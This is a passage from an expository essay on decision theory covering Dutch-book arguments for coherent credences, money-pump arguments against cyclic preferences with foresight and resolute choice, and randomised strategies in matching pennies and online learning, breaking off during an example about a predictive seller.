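It is also unclear how an incoherent person should calculate expected value. If the barbecue man is certain that the day will be wet or dry, he could count the 60 euros as a certain cost and weight only the prize. He would then get 0.6 × 100 − 60 = 0 and buy the ticket. Hedden discusses a similar case in a footnote. Someone has a credence of 0.2 in each of A, B and C, exactly one of which is true, but 0.8 in "B or C". An act gains 3 if A is true and loses 1 otherwise. If she treats B and C separately, the act's expected value is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2. If she treats them as one outcome, it is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.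 Hedden grants that this may show what is wrong with breaking the addition axiom, since her credences support both acting and not acting. It wouldn't apply to people who break only the axiom about propositions that must be true.

If Hedden is right, the Dutch-book argument can still be used to show that most incoherent credences are irrational, provided we accept Negation Coherence on other grounds. He suspects we would have to accept it as a basic requirement, without further argument.

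### Absent bookmakers and Czech books

Suppose that credences do fix prices, and that the barbecue man would pay 60 euros for each ticket. It still isn't obvious why he should care about a bookmaker who may never turn up. Hájek compares him to someone planning a trip to Venice. She could rule out a painful death in Venice by staying at home, but nobody cancels a holiday for that reason alone. Whether she should go depends on how likely such a death is and how much she wants to see Venice. Similarly, the danger of incoherence depends on how many bookmakers are about. Hájek notes that the bookmaker need not be cunning, since a fool could stumble on the right bets, but most of us rarely meet either kind.

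A certain loss isn't always the worst option. Losing a penny for certain is better than taking a 99.9 per cent chance of losing a million dollars.

Hájek also points out that the same credences make a certain gain possible. The barbecue man's price for each ticket is 60 euros, whether he buys or sells. If someone buys both tickets from him, he takes in 120 euros, pays out 100, and is 20 euros better off whatever the weather. Hájek calls this a Czech book. A coherent person's prices allow no Czech book, so there seems to be an equally good argument that everyone ought to be incoherent.

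According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek's repair counts favourable bets as acceptable, as well as fair ones. A bet is favourable if the person's own credences give it a positive expected gain. The change is sensible in any case, because someone who would pay 70 euros for a ticket would presumably be glad to get it for 60.

A coherent woman's bets on rain illustrate the repair. Her credence is 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain. Somebody offers her a 100-euro ticket on rain for 60 euros and a 100-euro ticket on no rain for 20. Both are bargains by her credences, so she buys them. She pays 80 euros and collects 100 whether or not it rains, so she is certain to gain 20. Coherent people can therefore have certain gains too, and the Czech-book argument loses its premise that only incoherent people can.

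The original argument still holds, because the averaging proof that coherent people cannot be made to lose for certain at their own prices also covers bets with an expected gain above zero. Coherent and incoherent people are therefore both open to a certain gain, but only incoherent people are open to a certain loss.

This removes the symmetry without making the loss any more likely. Vineberg observes that a person who lived among generous "Czech bookies" would do well to stay incoherent. A bookmaker who wants to make money will choose the side that pays him, and incoherent prices are a weakness against such an opponent. Hájek describes a game of this kind, based on an idea of de Finetti's. The Agent announces her numbers, and an opponent called the Dutchman sees them and sets the stakes. She cannot force a gain, because he can always set the stakes to zero, but he can force a loss on her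 if and only if her numbers are incoherent. Whether daily life resembles this game is an empirical question.

Credences can also be imprudent to hold without being bad beliefs. David Christensen asks us to imagine a Bayesian Thought Police who torture anyone with incoherent credences. Having such credences there would be very unwise, but the torture wouldn't show that anything was wrong with them as beliefs.

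### The book as a sign of inconsistency

Many defenders of the argument accept all this and say that the argument was never about losing money. They follow Ramsey, who objected to choices that depend on the form in which the options are offered. Brian Skyrms developed this objection into an interpretation of the argument in which the laws of probability are conditions for giving the same betting arrangement the same value however we describe it.

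Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, treats the bookmaker as a character in a drama. An incoherent person evaluates the same thing in two different ways at the same time, which he calls "divided-mind inconsistency". The woman with the weather tickets does this when she prices the same cover at both 60 cents and 50 cents. The bookmaker only sells her the cover at the higher price and buys it back at the lower. She holds both prices whether or not he exists, so she would still be inconsistent if she refused to bet or moved to a town without bookmakers.

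Armendt considers divided-mind inconsistency a flaw in a person's judgements, but he doesn't think it makes her crazy or blameworthy. He also allows that it might be rational for her to be inconsistent if somebody offered her a large enough prize for it, though her beliefs would still be flawed.

It isn't clear that every incoherent person has a divided mind. Vineberg argues that someone can break the rules of probability with a single evaluation. Suppose a woman's only mistake is a credence of 0.90 in "it will rain tomorrow or it won't". A bookmaker can buy from her, for 90 cents, a ticket that must pay a euro. She loses 10 cents, though she has priced nothing twice. Armendt could answer that the ticket is as good as a euro, and she surely values a euro at a euro. But this assumes that she ought to see the equivalence, and Hájek wonders whether failing to see it is inconsistency. It looks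 more like an oversight, especially when the proposition is a difficult theorem.

For the addition axiom, the problem is again the package principle. The weather woman gives two evaluations of the same thing only if she values the pair of tickets at 60 cents. Patrick Maher and others deny that she has to. She might pay 30 cents for either ticket alone but only 50 for both, and then her two evaluations of the cover would match. Armendt thinks that values do add up in the cases that matter for the argument. That seems right for one-euro tickets on the weather, but it is an extra assumption about what she wants, and the axioms are only about what she believes.

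In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, Christensen (1996) objects to bringing in wants at all. If a man is more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow, something has gone wrong in his thinking, but Christensen finds it hard to believe that the fault lies in his preferences. A creature with beliefs and no preferences could make the same mistake. One could reply that being confident of rain partly consists in wanting a ticket on rain. But then it would presumably also consist partly in being confident of "rain or snow", and the whole discussion assumes that people can have the first belief without the second. If so, they can also be confident of rain without wanting the ticket.

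Christensen instead says that credences "sanction" certain bets as fair. A person with a credence of 2/3 in rain may have good reasons not to bet on it, but other things being equal, she should regard odds of 2 to 1 as fair. If her beliefs sanction each bet in a set that we can prove in advance will lose overall, something is wrong with her beliefs. Christensen offers this as a way to show that the probability axioms fit with things we already find plausible, not as a conclusive proof.

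According to Hájek, Vineberg finds the notion of sanctioning too vague and argues that every way of making it precise brings preferences back in. In 2004, Christensen tried to answer such worries by starting with "simple agents", who value only money and value every euro equally. He argued that if incoherent beliefs are defective in simple agents, they are defective in everyone. Vineberg replies that a bet looks fair to a simple agent because of her beliefs combined with her desire for money, so we can't attribute the defect to her beliefs alone.

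Maher criticised both versions. He also rejected a related argument by Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who identified a credence with the betting quotient a person regards as fair and tried to explain fairness without mentioning preferences or utility. Maher argued that fairness can't be explained without them, and Vineberg agrees. In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001), Christensen acknowledges that the representation theorems face a similar problem, since they too connect beliefs to preferences.

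Vineberg's conclusion is more limited. If someone with incoherent credences evaluates bets by their expected value, the evaluations are self-defeating, and we can discover this without knowing anything about the weather. This is a real defect, but Vineberg sees no proof that all beliefs must guide choices in this way, or that a sensible person would always take the trouble to remove the defect.

### Two people, or one person on two days

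In 1991, Christensen raised a problem about where the inconsistency has to be. Suppose a husband has a credence of 0.5 that tomorrow will be cloudy, and his wife has a credence of 0.9. A bookmaker sells the husband a £5 ticket that pays £10 if it isn't cloudy, which is a fair price given his credence. The bookmaker sells the wife a £9 ticket that pays £11 if it is cloudy, which she values at £9.90.

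| | Husband's ticket | Wife's ticket | The couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | −£5 | +£2 | −£3 |
| Not cloudy | +£5 | −£9 | −£4 |

The couple are certain to lose money, but neither of them need be irrational. They may disagree because only she has seen the forecast. They would have to agree about everything to rule out such losses.

The stakes come from *How to lose your memory without losing your money* (Bradley 2024), which applies them to one person at two times. On Sunday, a man has a credence of 0.5 in clouds on Monday, and he buys the husband's ticket. On Monday he sees clouds, raises his credence to 0.9 and buys the wife's. He is now certain to lose either £3 or £4. Yet the second purchase was sensible, because it reduced his expected loss, as of Monday, from £4 to £3.10. Only someone who never changes their mind is completely safe from losses like this. Christensen concluded that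 being open to a certain loss across time is not a sign of irrationality.

This matters for Lewis's argument that people should update by conditionalisation, because Lewis's bookmaker trades both before and after the person learns something. Skyrms and Armendt defend the argument by pointing out that it is an objection to a plan for updating. The football supporter has her conditional credence of 0.6 and her plan to drop to 0.5 on the same day, so she has conflicting attitudes at one time.

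But a person can also foresee a change in her beliefs without endorsing it. In another of Christensen's examples, a man has taken a drug that will make him believe, an hour from now, that he can fly. A bookmaker who knows this can guarantee a profit by placing bets with him before and after the change. To protect himself, the man would have to start believing now that he will be able to fly, which would be irrational. His present credences are coherent, so the example also shows that the fourth premise holds only for bets made at one time.

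Bradley tries to separate the harmless cases from the worrying ones. He defines an explicit Dutch strategy as one in which the person knows, each time he bets, the terms of all the other bets and that they belong to the strategy. Such a strategy can't exploit someone who is merely going to learn something. If the man knew on Sunday that he would pay £9 for the second ticket on Monday, he could infer that he was going to see clouds, so he would raise his credence at once and refuse the first ticket. A bookmaker who knows no more than the man does can't tell which way the man's credence will move, so he can't tell which side to sell him first.

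Forgetful people are safe for a similar reason. If a man learns that a bet he is offered would complete a Dutch strategy, he can work out that he used to be more confident, and he should trust his earlier self. According to Bradley, people can be exploited this way only when neither self trusts the other, as might happen before and after a religious conversion. Bradley calls such a person incoherent over time but doesn't think that she must be irrational, since she might wrongly expect a conversion and then change her mind for good reasons instead.

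In *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) observes that an outsider can make money from any group whose members disagree, by acting as a middleman for bets between them, or whose members want different things, by arranging trades. We don't usually call this exploitation, because the members are willing customers and a middleman who can arrange trades more cheaply than they can usually leaves them better off. Once they have made all the bets they want with one another, the odds in their market are coherent, so the outsider has helped to make the group look like a single rational agent. Hanson concludes that avoiding exploitation can't be the main reason to be rational. He suspects that we care so much about consistency in individuals because it shows off a good mind.

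One weakness of the comparison is that members of a group each have their own money, so a bet between them moves money from one to another, and the middleman's cut pays for a service they both wanted. But when the barbecue man buys a ticket on rain and another on a dry day, all the money is his own, and his 20 euros buy him nothing. Hanson partly answers this by pointing out that keeping one mind consistent also takes effort, and that other people are often better than we are at spotting our contradictions. If checking every belief against every other would take the man more than 20 euros' worth of effort, he might do better to let the bookmaker find the mistake.

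## Cyclic preferences, foresight and planning

A money pump takes a series of trades, so its victim has time to see that they lead to a loss. Much of the debate about cyclic preferences is therefore about whether someone who knows which offers are coming can avoid the loss by planning ahead, without changing her preferences.

The argument goes back to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* quotes their example. A Mr S. prefers being a full professor on $5,000 to being an associate professor on $5,500, and prefers being an associate professor on $5,500 to being an assistant professor on $6,000. But he also prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship. The head of his department charges him $25 to move up from assistant to associate professor, and another $25 to become a full professor. The head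 then offers to make him an assistant professor again, since he prefers that to being a full professor.

### Three offers and three fees

The tenant who compares flats two at a time has the same pattern of preferences: she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose she rents flat C, and a letting agent charges 10 euros for each move. He will offer her B, then A, then C again, but will stop if she refuses an offer. The fee is small enough that she would always pay it to get a flat she prefers.

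| Offer | If she refuses | If she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Move from C to B | Flat C, nothing paid | Offer 2 follows |
| 2. Move from B to A | Flat B, 10 euros paid | Offer 3 follows |
| 3. Move from A to C | Flat A, 20 euros paid | Flat C, 30 euros paid |

If she treats each offer as the only one she will get, she accepts all three, pays 30 euros in total, and ends up living where she started.

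Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone in this position would see what was happening and stop. "He need not act as if he wore blinders," Schick wrote. The money pump would still work on a tenant who didn't know which offers were coming, but she would lose because the letting agent knew more than she did, which is no more a sign of irrationality than buying a rain ticket from a meteorologist.

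Schick's objection doesn't specify which offer the tenant should refuse. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), works this out by backward induction. The tenant starts with the last choice, predicts what she would do there, and takes that prediction as given when she considers the choice before it.

At the third offer, she would be in flat A. She prefers C to A even after another fee, so she would accept. At the second offer, refusing gets her flat B for 10 euros, while accepting leads to flat C for 30. She prefers B, so she refuses. At the first offer, refusing leaves her in C and accepting gets her B for 10 euros, so she accepts. She moves once and ends up in a flat she likes better than the one she had.

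It would be odd, but she might prefer C for 30 euros to B for 10. She would then accept the second and third offers if she got that far, so she refuses the first. Rabinowicz shows that the same protection extends to any number of flats and rounds, as long as a refusal ends the offers. Someone who correctly foresees where a series of trades will end won't start it unless she prefers that outcome to what she has.

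### An exploiter who keeps coming back

In 1997, Rabinowicz found a pump that works on people who reason in this way. The persistent exploiter makes exactly three offers, and if the tenant refuses one, his next offer is the same. What she ends up with therefore depends only on how many times she moves.

| Number of moves | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Flat C, nothing paid |
| One | Flat B, 10 euros paid |
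| Two | Flat A, 20 euros paid |
| Three | Flat C, 30 euros paid |

She prefers each result to the one above it. At the last offer, she would therefore accept whatever the letting agent proposed, because one more move is an improvement and no offers follow. At the second offer, she can predict that she will accept the last one, so accepting leads to one more move in total than refusing, and she accepts.

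At the first offer, she knows that she will accept the other two. If she refuses now, she will move twice, pay 20 euros and end up in flat A. If she accepts, she will move three times, pay 30 euros and end up in flat C. She prefers C, so she accepts, knowingly paying 30 euros to stay in her own flat. Refusing all three offers would have cost her nothing, but she knew that she would accept the last two.

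This requires that her preferences stay the same throughout and that the fees never outweigh them. It also requires her to trust herself to choose rationally later, in circumstances where she might have little reason to. To apply backward induction, she has to ask what she would do after refusing the first offer, although refusing it is supposed to be irrational. Someone who had just done something irrational might well doubt that her next choice would be any better.

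Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, shows how such doubts could stop the pump. Suppose the tenant expects that if she accepted the first offer, she would foolishly refuse the other two and be stuck in flat B. If she refuses the first offer, she expects to accept the other two and get flat A. She prefers A to B even with the extra fee, so she refuses. Accepting would therefore have been irrational, which means she predicts that she would choose irrationally only after she had already done so once.

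Rabinowicz suggests that in a short pump an agent could treat an earlier lapse as an isolated mistake. Dougherty answers in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that one lapse may be enough to shake some people's confidence, and he proposes a pump that doesn't depend on predictions. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. For a small fee, a seller offers to swap her vanilla for a strawberry, then a strawberry for a chocolate, then a chocolate for a vanilla. Each swap gets her a pint she likes better than the one she gives up, whether or not she accepts the other two. If she accepts all three, she again has one pint of each flavour, but less money.

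This pump works only if the goods come in separate units, the person's taste for one pint doesn't depend on what else is in her freezer, and her choice about one swap doesn't affect her choices about the others. It therefore doesn't work against the tenant, who rents one flat at a time.

### Paying before anything has happened

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a pump that does work on her and requires much less trust in her future rationality. The tenant now starts in flat A. The letting agent first offers to go away for 10 euros. If she refuses, he offers her flat B for free, and if she refuses that, flat C, also for free. He stops as soon as she accepts an offer.

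She pays the 10 euros, although she could keep flat A for free by refusing all three offers. At the third offer she would swap A for C, because she prefers C to A. Refusing B at the second offer therefore means ending up in C. She prefers A to B, but she can't count on keeping A, so she would take B, which she prefers to C. This means that if she refuses the first offer, she will end up in B, and she would rather pay 10 euros and stay in A.

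Every choice that backward induction recommends here would end the offers, so we can defend its advice without assuming anything about how she would behave after an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue by contradiction. Suppose that it is rational to refuse the first offer. She then reaches the second offer still rational and still trusting her own rationality. Suppose that it is rational to refuse this one too. At the second offer, she would know that she would go on to swap A for C at the third. But she prefers B to C, so refusing B would be irrational, which contradicts the second supposition. She must therefore accept B at the second offer, so refusing the first offer gets her B. She could have had A for 10 euros at the first offer, and she prefers A to B even at that price, so refusing it was irrational.

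Rabinowicz had come close to this in 2001, in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, which also avoids the disputed assumption about trust. But the agent in that problem only misses a free gain and doesn't pay anyone.

The tenant's loss can also be much larger than 10 euros. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the series so that the flats are offered repeatedly at prices one cent apart, starting with an offer to keep A for $1,000,000.02. A tenant who reasons by backward induction will pay it. This works only if a cent never outweighs her preference between two flats, however much she would already have paid, which is hard to believe of many people. Gustafsson considers the amount irrelevant, because paying anything at all for what one could have kept for free shows irrationality.

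To conclude from the pump that the tenant's preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs two further claims. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. The second is that if her preferences would force her to do this in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because whether someone is rational doesn't depend on luck. The traveller to Venice may sensibly ignore a remote danger, but Gustafsson uses an imaginary letting agent to test the tenant's preferences, so it doesn't matter how likely she is to meet one.

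Rabinowicz accepts that people with cyclic preferences can lose money in this way but doubts that this makes the preferences irrational. He thinks we should also ask what grounds people have for them, and these can be respectable. Suppose a man saves a minute whenever he cuts across a lawn. One more crossing never makes a visible difference to the grass, so he always prefers to cross once more. But he also prefers no crossings to a thousand, which would wear the lawn bare. These preferences form a cycle, and it is difficult to say which he ought to give up.

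### Keeping to a plan

The tenant could avoid all these losses by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and then doing so. Edward McClennen defended this policy, which he called resolute choice, in a 1990 book. A resolute agent looks at all the results she could reach, picks one, and follows the steps that lead to it, even if she later prefers to do something else.

The tenant thinks each of the three flats is worse than one of the others, so if she has to choose from all three at once, she will prefer another flat to whichever one she takes. Gustafsson argued in 2013 that this alone shows cyclic preferences are irrational, even without an exploiter.

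Levy replies that preferences between pairs needn't determine a choice among three. In an example he borrows from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to going mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would seem cowardly when he could go mountaineering instead. If he can choose from all three, he may happily go to Rome, which seems cultured rather than cowardly.

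Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the person can make a rational choice from the whole set of options, and vicious if she can't. Resolute choice helps only with benign cycles, because in a vicious one there is no plan worth adopting. The tenant's cycle is probably benign. Each flat beats one of the others and loses to the other, so she might reasonably regard all three as equally worth choosing when she sees them together. But she wouldn't choose flat A with a 10-euro fee when she could have it without one.

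Suppose she decides to keep flat A, and has refused to pay the letting agent or take flat B. He now offers her flat C, which she prefers to A. Keeping to her decision means refusing C, and it isn't clear why she should. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how a resolute person manages to refuse, and finds none of them convincing as a reply to the money-pump argument.

She might act against her preference. Gustafsson says that this would be irrational, because her preferences already take account of everything she cares about. David Gauthier defends it on the grounds that the plan has been good for her, since without it she would have paid 10 euros. Gustafsson accepts that this was a reason to adopt the plan at the first offer. But at the third offer nobody is asking her for 10 euros any more, and her only alternative to A is a flat she likes better.

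As Rabinowicz reports it, McClennen's own explanation is that adopting a plan changes how a person judges her later options. Once she has decided to keep A, she comes to prefer it to C. This would save her money, but she would do it by giving up one of the preferences in the cycle, which Gustafsson counts as a success for the argument.

A plan might also make it impossible for her to accept the later offers, as the ropes made it impossible for Odysseus to go to the Sirens. Gustafsson replies that people can usually still break their plans, and that if she can bind herself, we should have listed that among her options at the start. We could then suppose that it costs more than she is willing to pay. Rabinowicz is more sympathetic to the idea that a plan can guide someone without binding her. He says that a resolute person still has to decide at each step whether to continue, so adopting a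 plan doesn't turn a series of choices into one.

She might instead care about keeping her resolutions, or about not being a money pump. Some writers call this a second-order preference, a preference about which of her other preferences to act on. Gustafsson thinks it belongs with all her other preferences. In that case her last choice is between "flat A, having kept to my plan" and "flat C, having broken it", and she may well prefer the first. Gustafsson objects that merely having made a plan gives her no reason to stick to it. He thinks it is equally irrational to care about having missed the chance of something free, because that loss is a sunk cost.

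This seems to be his most disputable reply. Many people value keeping their resolutions, and they aren't obviously making a mistake. The remaining account requires only that the tenant keep to a plan unless she prefers to depart from it. This doesn't help her, because she does prefer to depart from it, though it matters for people with incomplete preferences.

Rabinowicz takes a middle position. The ability to keep to a plan varies from person to person and tends to weaken over longer periods. It is useful, but he doesn't think rationality requires it. He suggests that people should choose only among the plans they expect to carry out. A strong-willed tenant would plan to keep flat A and pay nothing, while a weak-willed one would pay the 10 euros. Each would have chosen sensibly given what she knew about herself.

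### Offers without end

If even people with consistent preferences could become money pumps, the argument would count against their preferences too. Suppose a man has no cyclic preferences and simply likes having more money. Somebody offers him one euro after another, without end. He can stop at any time by refusing the next euro, and he keeps what he has. But if he never refuses, he has to give everything back and pay 10 euros as well.

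The agent in this example maximises expected utility. However many euros he already has, one more seems worth taking. But if he takes them all, he loses 10 euros, when he could have refused the first offer and lost nothing. His situation resembles Eve's with the apple.

Gustafsson answers that foresight protects this man even though it didn't protect the tenant. If rationality required him to accept every offer, he would predict at the first one that he was going to accept all the rest. Accepting the first offer would therefore cost him 10 euros overall and refusing it would cost nothing, so he should refuse. This contradicts the assumption, so rationality can't require him to accept every offer.

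That leaves open whether he may accept them all. Gustafsson rules this out with a more cautious form of backward induction. It forbids an option if some outcome that rational choices could lead to after it is worse than every outcome they could lead to after the alternative. If accepting every euro were permissible, taking the first could end in a 10-euro loss, which is worse than refusing it, so he should refuse.

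This shows that he isn't forced into a loss, but not what he should do. Refusing the first euro seems too timid. If he plans to stop after a thousand, he will have no reason to stop when he gets there, because a thousand and one would be better. Gustafsson only sketches an answer. The man should ignore any reason that he would no longer find compelling later, and since every stopping point is arbitrary, this seems to leave him with what he started with. Alternatively, he could roll dice to give himself a small fixed chance of refusing each offer, which would make him practically certain to stop at some point. But when a roll meant he should stop, he might be tempted to roll again.

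Whatever this man does, he passes up money he could have had for certain. Gustafsson therefore can't treat missing a sure gain as a sign of irrationality, because then the man would be irrational too. Gustafsson relies only on cases in which someone pays for what she could have kept. The 2020 pump, in which the tenant pays, is therefore more useful to him than Rabinowicz's earlier one, in which the agent misses a gain.

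### Safety without consistency

In 2001 the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden asked how consistent people's behaviour has to be for money pumps not to work on them. Their answer uses two properties. The first is invulnerability, which means, roughly, that no series of trades can leave a person with what she could have kept, minus a payment. Someone who refuses every trade is invulnerable but also misses every bargain, so Cubitt and Sugden add maximal opportunism, which roughly requires a person to take the sure gains within her reach.

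They proved that behaviour can have both properties while meeting none of the standard consistency conditions. One condition is that a person's choices fit a single ranking of the options. Another is the sure-thing principle, that whatever two gambles have in common should not affect the choice between them.

To see how this is possible, suppose the tenant follows a simple rule. Before she does anything, she lists every result the offers could lead to. She crosses out any result that leaves her with the same flat as another but less money. She chooses from the rest in any way she likes, then follows the steps that lead to her choice.

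In the pump that begins with the demand for 10 euros, she crosses out "flat A, 10 euros paid" and keeps A, B and C on the list, so she pays nothing whichever she picks. If one of the results were flat A with a 10-euro gift, she would cross out flat A without the gift, so she wouldn't miss a free gain either.

The rule doesn't restrict how she chooses between different flats. She can choose A from A and B, B from B and C, and C from C and A. If the list contains gambles, she can cross out any that always pays less than another and still let a prize shared by two of the remaining gambles affect her choice between them. A money pump depends on getting her to accept the same thing with less money, and she can avoid this without making her other preferences consistent.

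This works only if she knows what the offers will be. If she doesn't, she can still protect herself by remembering where she has lived and refusing any trade that would return her to an old flat with less money than she had when she last lived there. She might miss some gains this way, but nobody can make her pay to go round the cycle.

Cubitt and Sugden also found that maximal opportunism and two further conditions together guarantee choices that fit a single ranking and obey the sure-thing principle. Anyone who wants to derive ordinary consistency from their result therefore has to defend those two conditions as well as the wish to avoid money pumps and take free gains.

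In 2017, Arif Ahmed proposed a related policy called self-regulation, which tells people to avoid, if they can, any option that could rationally lead to a result they would never pick from the full list. The tenant would never pick flat A with a 10-euro fee from a list that includes flat A without the fee, so she refuses to pay the letting agent to go away. Gustafsson finds a similar idea in Cubitt and Sugden.

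Gustafsson objects that the case for backward induction still applies to the tenant, so she should expect to end up in flat B if she refuses. He also designed a money pump that self-regulation can't stop. Suppose the tenant is about to enter a draw for flat A, B or C, with an equal chance of getting each. The letting agent asks for 10 euros to leave her alone. If she refuses, he will offer after the draw to swap her flat for the one she prefers to it, for 20 euros.

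Suppose she would pay the 20 euros whichever flat she drew. She would end up with an equal chance of each flat and 20 euros less, so she does better to pay 10 euros now for the same chance. She would have picked neither result from the full list, which includes the draw with nothing to pay. But self-regulation forbids such results only if she can avoid them, and she can't, given what she will do later. A tenant who kept to a plan of refusing both offers would pay nothing.

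### Whether the past may count

To follow that plan, the tenant has to refuse, after the draw, a swap that she would have accepted if someone had offered it on its own. Gustafsson assumes that this can't be rational. His assumption, Decision-Tree Separability, is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from that point, not on how she got there.

The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson seems to assume people have no memory. His assumption is slightly different, since the tenant may remember every offer she has turned down, as long as she doesn't treat options she can no longer choose as reasons for or against the ones she still has.

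Rabinowicz also thinks that we should judge the rationality of each choice separately, but he uses this idea to defend the tenant. He compares her decisions at different times to those of Christensen's husband and wife, who lose money together though neither is irrational. Gustafsson rejects a similar comparison with two players in a game. The players do badly because they want different things, but the tenant wants the same things at every offer, so she ought to be able to cooperate with herself.

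McClennen would let her earlier plan guide her later choices. An example from the economist Mark Machina makes this seem natural. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one. The coin comes up for Abigail. If the past didn't matter, the mother would again prefer tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat.

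Gustafsson agrees that the mother should give Abigail the treat. He says that Abigail getting it fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly, and that the mother may care about the difference. But the tenant can distinguish her outcomes in the same way, and say that she cares whether she got flat C by breaking a resolution. Gustafsson allows the mother's concern and rejects the tenant's as irrational. He acknowledges that this puts a substantial restriction on what people may rationally prefer, which a purely formal theory of decision would not contain.

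## When unpredictable moves protect in contests and against threats

The victim of a money pump can see each offer before she answers it. A footballer who takes every penalty to the left has a different problem, because the goalkeeper can guess his move. Consistency doesn't help him, but he can make himself harder to predict by choosing a side at random.

### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, Anna and Ben each put down a coin, hidden under a hand. If both coins show the same side, Anna wins a dollar from Ben, and if they don't, he wins a dollar from her. Suppose Anna shows heads with probability p, and Ben knows p. If he shows tails, he wins with probability p and loses with probability 1 − p, so he gains 2p − 1 dollars on average. If he shows heads, he gains 1 − 2p. He takes whichever is better, so Anna's expected loss per round is

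|2p − 1|

On average, a player loses a dollar a round if she always shows heads, 40 cents if she shows heads 70 per cent of the time, and nothing if she tosses a fair coin.

Anna can safely tell Ben that she will toss a fair coin, as long as he can't see how it lands. But being somewhat erratic isn't enough. If she shows heads 70 per cent of the time, nobody can be sure what she will do next, but she still loses 40 cents a round on average.

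Tossing a fair coin is Anna's minimax strategy, which minimises the most Ben can win on average if he knows her strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that both players have such a strategy in any two-player game with finitely many moves where one player's gain is the other's loss. He also proved that the most one player can guarantee herself on average equals the least the other can hold her to. In matching pennies, this amount is zero.

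Minimax play is cautious, so it can miss chances to profit when an opponent favours one move. If Ben shows heads 60 per cent of the time, Anna could win an average of 20 cents a round by always showing heads, but she wins nothing on average if she chooses by flipping a fair coin. If she switches to always showing heads, though, Ben may notice and start taking a dollar a round from her by always showing tails.

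### A rival who adapts

Anna wants to profit from any habits Ben has and to lose little if he has none. If Ben knows she uses a fixed method for learning from past rounds, such as showing whichever side he has shown more often, he can work out what she will show and do the opposite. She is then wrong in all 1,000 rounds.

The better of two simple rules, "always heads" and "always tails", would have made fewer mistakes. Exactly one of them is wrong in each round, so the better one is wrong at most 500 times. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses this example to prove that no deterministic method can guarantee fewer than twice as many mistakes as the best available rule.

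Anna can escape this by choosing among the rules at random. She starts by giving each of N rules a weight of 1. Whenever a rule is wrong, she multiplies its weight by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number. In each round, she picks a rule with probability proportional to its weight and follows it.

We can work out how many mistakes she should expect by following the total weight, which starts at N. Let q be the probability that she is wrong in a given round, which is the share of the weight on rules that are wrong in that round. The round multiplies the total weight by 1 − q + q × e^(−η). By a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma, this is at most e^(−ηq + η²/8). After T rounds, the total is therefore at most N × e^(−ηM + η²T/8), where M is her expected number of mistakes. But the total can't be smaller than the weight of the best rule alone, which is e^(−ηL) if that rule has made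 L mistakes. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

M − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and it then equals

√((T ln N)/2)

With two rules and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.074, so each mistake reduces a rule's weight by about 7 per cent. Anna should expect at most √(1,000 × 0.693 / 2) ≈ 18.6 more mistakes than the better rule. This limit holds even if Ben knows her method, the current weights and everything that has happened so far, provided he can't foresee the random draw.

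If Ben shows heads 600 times out of 1,000, always guessing heads makes 400 mistakes. Anna expects to make at most 418.6, so on average she finishes at least about 163 dollars ahead. If Ben plays the sequence that hurts her most, she loses at most about 37 dollars on average, or less than 4 cents a round. As the game gets longer, this loss per round shrinks towards zero, the average result that minimax play would have guaranteed her. According to the book *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, bounds like this one are enough to prove the classical minimax theorems.

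Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, proved a similar guarantee for an algorithm of their own. For two rules and 1,000 rounds, the guarantee limits the extra mistakes to about 24. They also showed that no method can improve on the constant in the square-root formula when there are many rules and many rounds. Some extra mistakes are unavoidable even in Anna's small case. If Ben tosses a fair coin, she can expect 500 mistakes whatever she does, while the better of the two fixed rules will, by luck, make only about 487.

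*Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) notes that, in total mistakes, randomised learners are "just" a factor of two better than deterministic ones in the worst case. Against a rival like Ben, though, that is enough for Anna to nearly break even instead of losing every round. If one of the rules is never wrong, she doesn't need to randomise. As *Prediction Learning and Games* explains, she can follow the majority of the rules that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those rules, so with 1,000 rules she makes at most nine mistakes.

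An unpredictable player also doesn't have to change moves often. *Prediction by Random-Walk Perturbation* (2013) describes a randomised forecaster whose expected excess is of the same order, even though it rarely changes its prediction. This can only work against a sequence that doesn't react to the forecaster. If Ben could react to Anna's guesses, he could show the opposite of her last one and win nearly every round.

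### A seller who predicts the buyer

A person can also lose money to someone who made a prediction about her yesterday. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe an offer of two closed boxes for a dollar each. The buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller put 3 dollars in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and both of them believe that her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. If he buys a box, it therefore contains the money with a probability of 0.25, and his average result is

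0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25 dollars

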